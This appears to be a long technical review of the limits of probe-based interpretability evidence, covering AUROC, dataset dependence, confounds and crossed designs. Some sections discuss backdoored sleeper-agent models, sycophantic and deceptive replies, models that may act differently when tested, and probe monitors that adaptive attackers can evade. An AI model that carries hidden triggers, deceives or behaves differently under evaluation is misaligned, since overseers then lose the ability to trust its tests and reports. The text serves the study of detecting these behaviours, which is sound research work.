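# Limits of probe-based evidence in interpretability: sensitivity, coverage and misleading structure

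## What a probe measures and what a probing result can claim

Probing methods test what information a neural network carries in its internal state. A researcher runs texts or images through a trained network, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of the input or output from those numbers. If the probe predicts well on examples it has not seen, the researcher concludes that the property is in some sense present in the network. Early studies probed word vectors and translation systems for grammar. More recent ones probe large language models for deception, truthfulness and requests for help with cyberattacks.

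How well a probing score supports a conclusion about a network depends on choices the researcher made before measuring it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022), a critical review of the method, writes the score as a function of not only the network under study but also the network's training data, the probe and the probe's training data.

### Activations and activation space

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token in the text.

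In a toy model, each activation might be a vector of only two numbers. For the film review "a quiet delight", the model might compute (3, 1) at layer 5 on the last token, and for "a tedious mess" it might compute (1, 2) at the same place. Both vectors are points in a plane. This plane is the activation space, which contains all vectors that could occur at that place in the model and has one dimension per number. Real activation spaces have far more dimensions. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, counted a few million features in each of the first few layers of Inception v3, an image classifier.

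A probe's result depends on which layer and token position it reads. Most current language models compute a token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so in the phrase "quiet delight", the activation on "quiet" contains no information from "delight". A probe that reads the wrong position can therefore miss a property that the model represents one word later.

### Building a linear probe

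Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the toy model's activations at layer 5 reveal if a review is favourable. The researcher collects reviews, labels them 1 (favourable) or 0 (unfavourable), and sets some aside as held-out data, which are examples not used to fit the probe. Held-out data may come from the same distribution as the training examples or from a different one, which is a harder test. The researcher runs every review through the model and records the activation on the last token. Because the model stays frozen throughout, Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, which take a reading without changing what they measure.

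Next comes the fitting. Logistic regression, the commonest linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the sum of −log p(h) over examples with label 1 and −log(1 − p(h)) over examples with label 0. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to this sum. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the predicted label changes across a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction.

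A simpler linear probe, the difference of class means, needs no iterative fitting. With m₁ as the average activation of the favourable reviews and m₀ as that of the unfavourable ones,

u = m₁ − m₀, and score(h) = u·h

In the toy model, three favourable training reviews give (3, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 0), and three unfavourable ones give (1, 2), (0, 1) and (2, 3). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the difference between them is u = (2, −1). The favourable reviews score 5, 6 and 4, and the unfavourable ones score 0, −1 and 1. A threshold of 2.5, halfway between the scores of the two averages, separates the two groups without error.

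The probe does worse on held-out data. Two new favourable reviews, at (3, 2) and (1, 0), score 4 and 2. Two new unfavourable ones, at (2, 1) and (1, 3), score 3 and −1. At the threshold of 2.5, the probe gets half of them wrong, which is no better than chance. But its ranking is better than chance. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the favourable review scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The two results differ because accuracy depends on a threshold and AUROC does not. Acting on a probe's output requires choosing a threshold, so a high AUROC alone does not show how well the probe will perform in use.

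### When the inputs do the probing

In some papers, "probe" instead means a set of inputs, and the researcher compares how the parts of a network respond to it. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard arrangement for image classifiers, which uses a "probe dataset" of pictures that people have labelled with concepts such as bed, sky or horse. One such method, Network Dissection, runs the pictures through the classifier and labels each neuron with the concept that best matches its responses.

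*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does something comparable with a small language model. Its probes are bodies of text, such as computer code or legal documents. It estimates how strongly each attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) responds when the data distribution shifts slightly towards each body of text. The results form a matrix with a row for each body of text and a column for each head. Each column is a response profile, the list of one component's responses to every probe in a suite. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) instead uses "response profile" for the responses of all components to a single token sequence.

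Researchers group components with similar profiles and look for a shared function. The grouping can only reflect differences that the inputs bring out. Two attention heads that behave differently only on Finnish text will be grouped together if the inputs contain no Finnish. The opposite error is a spurious cluster, which comes from the inputs, the probes or the analysis rather than from a distinction the model makes.

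### What goes into a probe suite

A probe suite is the whole set of choices in a study. It has four components:

- the concepts tested
- the probe inputs, meaning the texts or images on which the researcher records activations
- the type of probe
- the layers and token positions read

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, gives a fully specified example. The concepts are sentiment, tested on 10,662 sentences from film reviews, and spam, tested on 5,159 text messages. The probes are logistic regression and two small neural networks, and they read four depths and four token positions in each of three open models. Khatri also compared different numerical precisions, which brings the total to 768 probes for the two concepts.

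The listed components are not fully independent. Network Dissection needs images labelled for every concept, so choosing the images also determines the concepts. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) removes this dependence by accepting unlabelled images and taking its concepts from any body of text.

A probing result can depend on the token position where the probe is applied. Khatri reran the same models with different batch sizes and rounding, changes that carry no meaning. On the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed. Rounding sometimes led the model to write different text, and in those cases 12.9% of verdicts on generated tokens changed. This higher rate reflects the different input to the probes much more than any loss of stability in the probes themselves.

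A probe may also combine many token positions into one score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compare probes that average over all tokens with probes that take the highest-scoring ones. A harmful passage of ten tokens in a 10,000-token document gets only a thousandth of the weight in an average, so a probe that averages can easily miss it.

### Four claims of rising strength

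Researchers report probing results in phrases like "the model represents X". A phrase of that kind can stand for any of four claims:

1. Decodability: a probe of this type can predict the property from the activations at this place.
2. Identity: the probe responds to the intended concept and not to a substitute.
3. Use: the model's later computation draws on the information.
4. Completeness: the suite has found all the structure relevant to the question.

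A good held-out score directly supports only the narrow claim that the probe can decode the property. A layer can never contain more information about the input's label than the layer before it (the data processing inequality). Yet when Alain and Bengio fitted probes along the depth of ResNet-50, another image classifier, the error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, because the later layers had rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier can read. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a property is, and if the probe fails, the property may still be present in some other form. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list "not encoded" among the conclusions that low probe accuracy does not justify.

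The same survey describes an experiment that shows how much the claims can differ. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in its prompt, and then follows a hidden harmful policy. They built a difference-of-means probe from pairs of prompts that never mention the trigger. In one pair, someone asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, and it answers yes in one version and no in the other. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99.

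So the result establishes decodability for this model and these prompts, but it is much weaker evidence of identity, meaning which property the probe detects. The probe may work simply because, as MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest, the two groups of activations lie so far apart that they stay separate along many directions. If so, the score is little evidence that the probe detects the model's recognition of its own dangerous conduct, even though the training question was about danger. The trigger is also an obvious confound, a property that varies together with the intended concept in the probe inputs, so that a probe can use it instead. Every triggered prompt contains it, so a text search for the year would separate the prompts too, although only for someone who already knew what to search for. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing each activation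 monitor with a monitor that sees only the visible text, to find out what the activations add.

A probe's AUROC also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene by changing an activation or a component and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to remove a behaviour by editing what the probe found, but it may not matter for detection alone, because a probe can detect a behaviour reliably from information that doesn't cause it.

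No single probe can provide complete coverage. The sleeper-agent result does not show whether the same direction would detect a second hidden policy with a different trigger. Adding probes helps only up to a point because, as Belinkov notes, researchers must name a property before probing for it, and in practice they choose properties that existing datasets label, often in English. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) finds that the diversity of examples and the quality of labels similarly limit all methods that characterise neurons by the inputs that activate them.

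### Sensitivity, specificity and coverage

Sensitivity is the chance that a probe detects a property that is present. The term also covers how weak a signal the probe can detect. Specificity is the chance that the probe gives a negative result when the property is absent. In the toy example, with the threshold at 2.5, both are one half on the held-out reviews. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 raises sensitivity to 1 and leaves specificity at one half.

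Sensitivity and specificity are rates over single inputs, but the terms also apply to a whole study. A study that reports no sign of deception in a model should estimate how often the same procedure would have found deception in a model that had it. A positive control, a case in which the property is known to be present, helps with this estimate by testing whether the method can detect the property. Without one, a null result could simply mean that the method is too insensitive. When a study reports that a property is decodable, the concern is instead a false positive, so the check is on specificity. Control tasks provide this check by training the same probe on random labels to measure how much of the score the probe can produce by itself.

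To support a claim about identity, a probe's specificity has to hold on inputs that look like the target, because telling a request for malware from a recipe is easy. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse as their test domain partly because harmful prompts there closely resemble legitimate requests from people defending a network. They measured false alarms on "hard negatives" separately from false alarms on general benign traffic. Neither rate shows whether the model uses the information, since a probe with perfect sensitivity and specificity could still be reading information that the rest of the model ignores.

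Completeness requires coverage, which is the share of the relevant concepts, kinds of input, positions and directions that a probe suite samples. Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a large language model, so any coverage figure is relative to a list that someone wrote down.

### From grammar to monitoring

Belinkov traces probing to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight tested how much syntax a neural translation system had learned without anyone building it in, and Alain and Bengio applied probes to image classifiers. Many findings followed, mostly about which layers encode which linguistic properties. Probing then drew criticism. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, recall that many poorly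 designed probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. This led to better controls. Linear probes later returned in work on large language models, where Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that they had many of the same weaknesses, including the lack of causal evidence.

By 2025 and 2026, developers had started using probes to monitor deployed models. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. At Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 against about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information, and concluded that such probes might be viable as the first stage of a defence. Probes are cheap to run because the model computes its activations anyway.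 Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes perform about as well as prompted language models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

When a probe is used as a monitor, its mistakes let attacks through or turn away legitimate users at scale, whereas a mistaken probe in 2017 only added a wrong result to the list of linguistic findings. The Anthropic probe had a threshold that refused only 0.1% of ordinary conversations, but most of its alarms could still be false. If a service with that threshold handles a million harmless conversations and 100 attacks, and the probe catches 90 of the attacks, it also raises 1,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in twelve is real. The rates measured in development also may not hold in use. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones, and that even their improved designs did little against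 attackers who adapt to the defence.

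## Choosing the inputs: how the dataset decides what is found

Researchers often choose probe inputs for convenience, because a corpus is public or already labelled. That choice can determine which concept a neuron appears to represent and which direction a probe finds, even though the network stays the same. Two studies from 2021 and 2022 established this problem in models that are now old. Results from 2026 on newer language models are more mixed.

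### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied what individual neurons represent in BERT, a 2018 language model. They took 624,712 sentences from four English corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final-layer activation on a marker token at the start of the text, which researchers commonly use to represent the whole sentence. This activation has 768 numbers, and they treated each as a neuron. To interpret a neuron, they read the ten sentences from one corpus with the highest values for it.

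Neuron 221's top sentences followed a different pattern in each of three corpora. In the Quora data, they asked what a particular song means. In the question-answering passages, they opened with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who read only one of these corpora would have reached a clear interpretation that the other two contradicted.

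Two annotators then looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Some sets came from the top of a neuron's ranking, some came from the top of the ranking along a random direction in activation space, and some were drawn at random from a corpus. The annotators knew the corpus but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or randomly drawn.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences fitting the pattern |
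|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Each neuron showed about 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora, so neuron 221 was not unusual. The result for random directions is a more serious problem, because if a randomly chosen direction looks as meaningful as a neuron, meaningful-looking top sentences are no evidence that the neuron is a special unit of the model's computation. The samples are too small to rule out a difference of about 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions, but the rates for both are far above the rate for random sentences.

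### Why the corpora disagreed

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each corpus occupies its own region, and a linear classifier could tell the four corpora apart with high accuracy. Suppose the space had only two dimensions, with the Quora questions around (0, 5) and the novel sentences around (0, −5), and a researcher sorted each set by the first coordinate, which is one neuron's activation. The top questions might lie near (2, 5) and the top novel sentences near (2, −5). Both groups activate the neuron equally, but they are ten units apart and may have nothing in common.

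This explains why the patterns differ. The patterns arise in the first place because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so ten sentences from one corner of a region tend to share a topic or a form. To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with those between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. The two sets of similarities overlapped more for directions that annotators had found meaningful (an average score of 0.026, against 0.010 for the others). The difference is statistically clear over all corpora together, but weaker within the question-answering passages and the Wikipedia sample. Annotators also contributed to the illusion, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

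The study distinguishes three ways in which a model might represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more sentences with the concept.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region where one dataset's activations lie.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept becomes steadily more common.

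To look for directions, the researchers divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single corpus, and for 1.9% in all four corpora. The chance rate is 1.7% for one corpus but about one in 13 million for four independent corpora, so some global directions do exist. But they mostly involve common words such as "can", "is" and "was", and a trend found in one corpus held in all four less than a tenth of the time.

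Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, but later papers have not always done so. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes features of the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, taking its activating examples from a single text collection per model. These features come from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many rarely active parts. The features may be easier to describe than BERT's neurons, but examples from one collection cannot show whether a description also holds for other text.

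### Two image collections, one classifier

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar dependence in an image classifier. They explained the same ResNet-18, which sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on the dataset. For example, neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

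The researchers checked whether the same neuron responded to both concepts, such as pool tables and horses, and found that its score for the label from the other collection usually fell below 0.04, the method's threshold for a strong response. But some of the labels were weak. Neuron 257 was labeled "tent" on ADE20k with a score of 0.042 and "bus" on Pascal with a score of 0.279. At least part of the disagreement therefore arises because the method reports the best available label even when its score barely passes the threshold.

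They also compared concept activation vectors, the directions of linear probes for concepts such as "rock" or "ceiling". They trained probes for 32 concepts on each collection, and these worked well, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.078 according to the paper's text and 0.087 according to its figure (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

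The researchers suspect that differences between the collections are the cause. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. The researchers advise choosing probe images that resemble the network's training data. This advice is sensible for a scene classifier but harder to apply to a large language model, whose training data cover a vast range of text.

### What a low cosine proves

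A small calculation shows that such low cosines don't imply that the network represents a rock in an ADE20k picture differently from a rock in a Pascal picture.

Let the presence of a concept shift activations by (2, 2) in both of two datasets, A and B. The only difference between the datasets is the noise, meaning everything else that makes activations vary. In A, the noise has variance 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second. In B, the variances are 9 and 1. If the noise is bell-shaped and the same for both classes, the best linear weights are

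w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. With independent coordinates, the formula simply divides each coordinate's shift by its noise variance. The weights are (2, 0.22) for A and (0.22, 2) for B. Each probe relies on the quieter coordinate, and the cosine between them is only 0.22.

Their performance follows from a standard formula for the AUROC of a linear probe:

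AUROC = Φ(s/√2), with s = w·(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(wᵀΣw)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and s is the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the noise in the scores. For the probe from A, the distance is 4.44. On A the noise has a standard deviation of 2.11, so s is 2.11 and the AUROC is 0.93. On B the first coordinate is noisy, and the same weights carry that noise into the scores. The standard deviation rises to 6.00, s falls to 0.74, and the AUROC falls to 0.70. The probe from B does equally badly on A.

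So two probes can point in very different directions, and lose much of their accuracy when swapped, even when the concept changes the activations in exactly the same way. The low cosines between concept activation vectors could therefore occur whether or not the concept is represented differently. The neuron labels need a separate explanation, because Network Dissection doesn't fit a direction.

Part of the problem is that an ordinary cosine treats every direction in activation space as equally important, including those along which the data hardly vary. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested a version that weights each direction by the variation in the target data:

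cos_M(u, v) = uᵀMv / (√(uᵀMu) · √(vᵀMv))

where M is the covariance matrix of the target data. They compared probes trained on one dataset with probes trained on another, using 24 datasets and three language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The weighted cosine predicted the AUROC after transfer almost perfectly, explaining at least 93% of its variation in every setting. The ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%. In the example above, the weighted cosine on dataset B is 0.48, more than double the ordinary one.

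The weighted cosine helps explain a failed transfer but is less useful for predicting one. Computing it requires a probe trained on labelled target data, and a researcher who has that data can measure the AUROC directly.

### Reading directions and encoding directions

The calculation involves two directions. The encoding direction, μ₁ − μ₀, is how activations move when the concept is present, and it is (2, 2) in both datasets. The reading direction, w, is the set of weights that best recovers the concept from activations, and it also depends on the noise. A trained probe provides a reading direction, but researchers often interpret it as the encoding direction.

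Neuroscientists met the same confusion earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a recording with two channels, one containing a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat and the other containing only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first is the best way to recover the signal, so the weights are 1 and −1. A surgeon who took a large weight as a sign of brain function would conclude that both channels carry the signal, and might cut in the wrong place. In another of the paper's examples, the optimal classifier gives a channel with no information about the class twice as much weight as the informative channel, because the uninformative channel helps cancel correlated noise.

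Multiplying a linear model's weights by the covariance matrix of the whole dataset gives the encoding direction, up to a scaling factor. In dataset A, this matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 10), because the gap between the classes adds 1 to every entry of the noise covariance. The probe's weights are proportional to (9, 1), and the product is (19, 19). Dataset B also gives (19, 19), so the two probes convert to the same encoding direction even though the cosine between them is 0.22. In a toy experiment in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), concept activation vectors taken from classifier weights also diverged from the true concept direction, while those computed as encoding directions recovered it.

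The difference of class means estimates the encoding direction without any conversion. In the example, using it as a probe gives an AUROC of 0.81 on both datasets, while a probe trained on one dataset scores 0.93 on that dataset and 0.70 on the other. A researcher who expects the inputs to change may therefore prefer the difference of means, even though it scores lower on the original data.

The encoding direction can still reflect features that happen to accompany the concept in the inputs. If most dogs in one collection stand on grass, the difference between its pictures with and without dogs will include grass. Encoding directions from two collections can then differ because the backgrounds differ. Only inputs that vary the animal and the background independently can show which of them a direction tracks.

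### Transfer in a large language model

Experiments on current models show that a probe's failure to transfer from one kind of statement to another can be poor evidence of what a model represents. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, to distinguish true statements from false ones. The statements covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than guessing (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. These results alone would suggest that the model has no truthfulness direction that covers both sycophantic lies and the other statements.

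But a single probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on every one. The toy example behaves similarly. Pooling A and B in equal parts gives an average noise variance of 5 in each coordinate, so the pooled probe weights the two coordinates equally and recovers the shared direction that each separate probe missed.

This kind of success is weaker evidence than it may seem. The model's activations have 8,192 dimensions, so a joint probe could add together several narrow directions, each of which matters on only one kind of data. The researchers define a truth direction only by what it can classify, so this sum would count as one. A harder test is to leave one kind of lie out of the joint training and check whether the probe still detects it.

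Transfer can also fail because of how the model was trained, whichever inputs are chosen. Ying and colleagues compared the chat model with its base version, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Probes for other kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. The assistant training had apparently moved sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods in activation space.

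### Changing one thing at a time

Datasets usually differ in style, topic and construction all at once, so a drop in AUROC between two of them can have many causes. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate these causes for probes that judge whether a medical answer is correct. They used four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They took 500 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and internet slang. A probe trained on the textbook versions reached a mean AUROC of 0.775 on held-out questions in the same style. They then changed the style, the medical specialty or the source of the questions.

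| What changed | Mean drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Corpus: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Corpus: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, a collection of Indian entrance-exam questions, the probes had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.60, little better than guessing. Question format wasn't the reason, because the AUROC stayed at 0.56 when the researchers rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of MedQA and kept the answers fixed. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how the exam's wrong answers were written, but they did not test this directly.

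They conclude that the truth direction largely holds across styles and specialties but fails on some new corpora. The ranking of the causes is less certain than it appears in the table. For each writing style, they reported the layer that did best on that style's test questions, but for each new corpus they kept the layer chosen on MedQA. This makes the drop for style look smaller by comparison. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the average drop for style ranged from 0.08 to 0.16. That is still smaller than the drop on MedMCQA, but under some rules it is larger than the drop on MMLU-medical.

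Two further results suggest ways to make such probes more robust. Training on a mixture of all four styles recovered an average of 0.06 on the three unfamiliar ones. On clinical shorthand, the hardest style, a difference-of-means probe beat logistic regression in every model, by 0.07 on average. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to logistic regression fitting the textbook style too closely. The same result would be expected if the encoding direction stayed fairly stable while the noise around it changed with the style.

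The rewritten questions might still be easier for a probe than real ones. On 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, the probes reached 0.70 and 0.68 in the two larger models, close to their scores on the artificial patient language. In the two smaller models, their scores fell to 0.61 and 0.54. All the main datasets consist of exam questions, so the study does not show how well the probes would work on a model's own free-form medical advice.

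### When a probe recognises the corpus

A probe can also benefit from cues in the dataset about where each text came from. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes on activations from seven models that turn text into vectors. The probes graded essays by language learners on the standard European scale, which starts at A1 for beginners. The dataset contained 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages. They measured agreement with the official grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

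The probes averaged 0.587 when training and test essays came from the same mixture of corpora, but only 0.379 when the researchers tested them on a corpus withheld entirely from training, a loss of about 35% (the paper gives 37.9%).

The probes could use an essay's language as a shortcut to its grade. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 have the grade A2 or B1. These grades are adjacent, so a probe that recognises Italian can guess either one and rarely be far wrong, without detecting anything about the writer's skill. This shortcut does not help on a corpus that the probe was not trained on.

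The models could still have a general representation of proficiency despite the fall. Grades also mean different things in different corpora, since some corpora use grades from expert raters, one uses comparisons by volunteers, and one uses the course the student was attending. Five of the seven languages have only one corpus, so withholding that corpus also withholds the language. A larger collection with several corpora per language could separate the effect of the corpus from that of the language, though it is harder to say how many kinds of input would be enough.

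The study's most informative comparison is with a baseline that ignores the models' activations and grades essays only by their length, average sentence length and average word length. On the familiar mixture, the probes beat this baseline by 0.141. On unseen corpora, the baseline scored 0.336 and the probes' lead shrank to 0.043. Counting letters, words and sentences was therefore enough to match most of the probes' performance on new corpora.

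## Separating the concept from what varies with it

Researchers can guard against shortcuts like those in the essay corpora by building inputs in which the concept varies separately from the features that usually occur with it. This takes more work than collecting labelled examples, and even a careful design can leave one of those features varying with the concept.

### Why accuracy favours shortcuts

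A probe's training does not use the meaning of the labels. If several properties predict the label, the probe gives most weight to those that separate the classes most cleanly in the activations.

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to distinguish evaluation prompts, which test the model, from deployment prompts, which come from ordinary users. In the training data, all the evaluation prompts are benchmark questions and all the deployment prompts are chat messages, so context and format always vary together. In a toy model with two-dimensional activations, an evaluation context shifts the first coordinate by 1, a benchmark format shifts the second by 4, and each coordinate has independent noise with variance 1. The best linear weights are then (1, 4), and the threshold halfway between the classes is 8.5. This probe correctly classifies 98% of prompts like its training data. But it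 labels 97% of user questions in benchmark format as evaluation, because their average score is 16, and only 3% of conversational evaluation prompts, because their average score is 1.

If the training data contain all four combinations of context and format equally often, format no longer predicts the label. The best weights become (1, 0), and the probe is 69% accurate in every combination. The first probe could have used the same information, but relying on it alone would have lowered that probe's accuracy by 29 percentage points. A researcher who tested each probe only on the kind of data it was trained on would choose the wrong one.

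### Building inputs that separate rival properties

A crossed design starts with a list of possible confounds, such as length, topic, vocabulary, format and the source of the text. The researcher then collects examples of every combination of the concept and these confounds, so that knowing a confound doesn't help to guess the label. Ten yes-or-no confounds and one yes-or-no concept would need 2,048 combinations, so in practice researchers cross the most worrying confounds and match or measure the others.

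Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used a partly crossed dataset for sycophancy. In one example, a user who claims to be a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agrees or names Kyrgyzstan. A probe could separate these two replies by detecting agreement rather than sycophancy. The dataset therefore also includes replies that rightly agree with a true claim, which a probe that detects only agreement would misclassify as sycophantic. These replies make up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples.

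| | User's claim is false | User's claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant agrees | Sycophantic (false reply) | Candid (true reply) |
| Assistant disagrees | Candid (true reply) | Not in the dataset (false reply) |

A probe that detects only falsehood would also score perfectly on this dataset, because every sycophantic reply in it is false and every candid reply is true. Adding replies that wrongly contradict a true claim would prevent this, because those replies are false but not sycophantic.

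Matched pairs control for many rival explanations at once by keeping everything except the concept the same. In Bajwa and Poesio's pairs for deception, the same unfinished fact follows a system prompt that describes the assistant as either honest or deceptive. A difference-of-means probe cancels whatever the two members share. The probe uses only activations on the fact's tokens, because the system prompt states the label in words. But those activations still carry information from earlier tokens, so the probe might detect a trace of the word "deceptive" instead of an intention to deceive. Bajwa and Poesio therefore base their conclusions on other test data, including role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

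The pairs for high-stakes situations are less closely matched. In one pair, one user asks for help designing a park and the other asks about a dam that might fail. The two requests differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in stakes, so a researcher can learn little from the pairing about which difference the probe uses.

When a concept rarely occurs naturally in a particular format or style, a language model can supply examples by restating prompts in that format or style while keeping their content. The researcher should rewrite examples of both classes. If only one class is rewritten, the probe may detect the rewriting model's phrasing instead of the concept.

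A classifier that uses only the words in a text shows how much of a probe's score word patterns could explain. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calls this classifier's score the floor. For a transfer test, the researcher trains the classifier on the same source dataset as the probe and applies it unchanged to the target dataset. A probe that beats the floor uses information beyond the word patterns the classifier can count. That information need not be the concept, because a simple word classifier also misses sentence structure and many other cues.

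### The format test of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use, and perhaps to behave differently in tests. If models do behave differently in tests, safety tests may make them look safer than they are after release. Much of the evidence for evaluation awareness comes from probes trained on benchmark prompts and chat messages, the same setup that fails in the toy example.

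In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested the same arrangement on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. The evaluation prompts came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three benchmarks of exam-style questions, and the deployment prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Devbunova trained a standard probe on 1,076 prompts from each class, matched for length.

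Devbunova then filled in the other two combinations. For conversational evaluation prompts, she used the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, she used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite suitable ShareGPT questions as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. She trained a second probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label.

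| Prompts | Label | Called "evaluation" by the standard probe | Called "evaluation" by the crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of MuTual dialogues | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT questions | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT questions rewritten as benchmark items | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

These figures are for layer 24, and other layers gave similar ones. The standard probe does well on the first and third groups, but it was trained on those prompts, so only the other two groups test how it generalises. On those, its output follows the format in almost every case.

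When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user questions in an academic tone but without benchmark structure, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so formal language isn't the cue. The first multiple-choice rewrites hid part of the effect because the model had sometimes filled in an answer, which went unnoticed at first. The probe classified only 55–70% of these rewrites as evaluation, and 94–95% after Devbunova removed the answers.

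The 94.5% are less clearly errors, because the label depends on where a question came from, which the model can't see. A reader who had only the text would probably call a user's question with four lettered options a test. But the experiment does show that the probe can't separate evaluation from benchmark format, so its accuracy on benchmarks and chats isn't evidence that it detects evaluation in any other form.

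### Did the crossed probe learn the concept?

Devbunova concludes that once format and context vary separately, the probe learns the underlying concept. The experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the second probe learned to recognise the sources.

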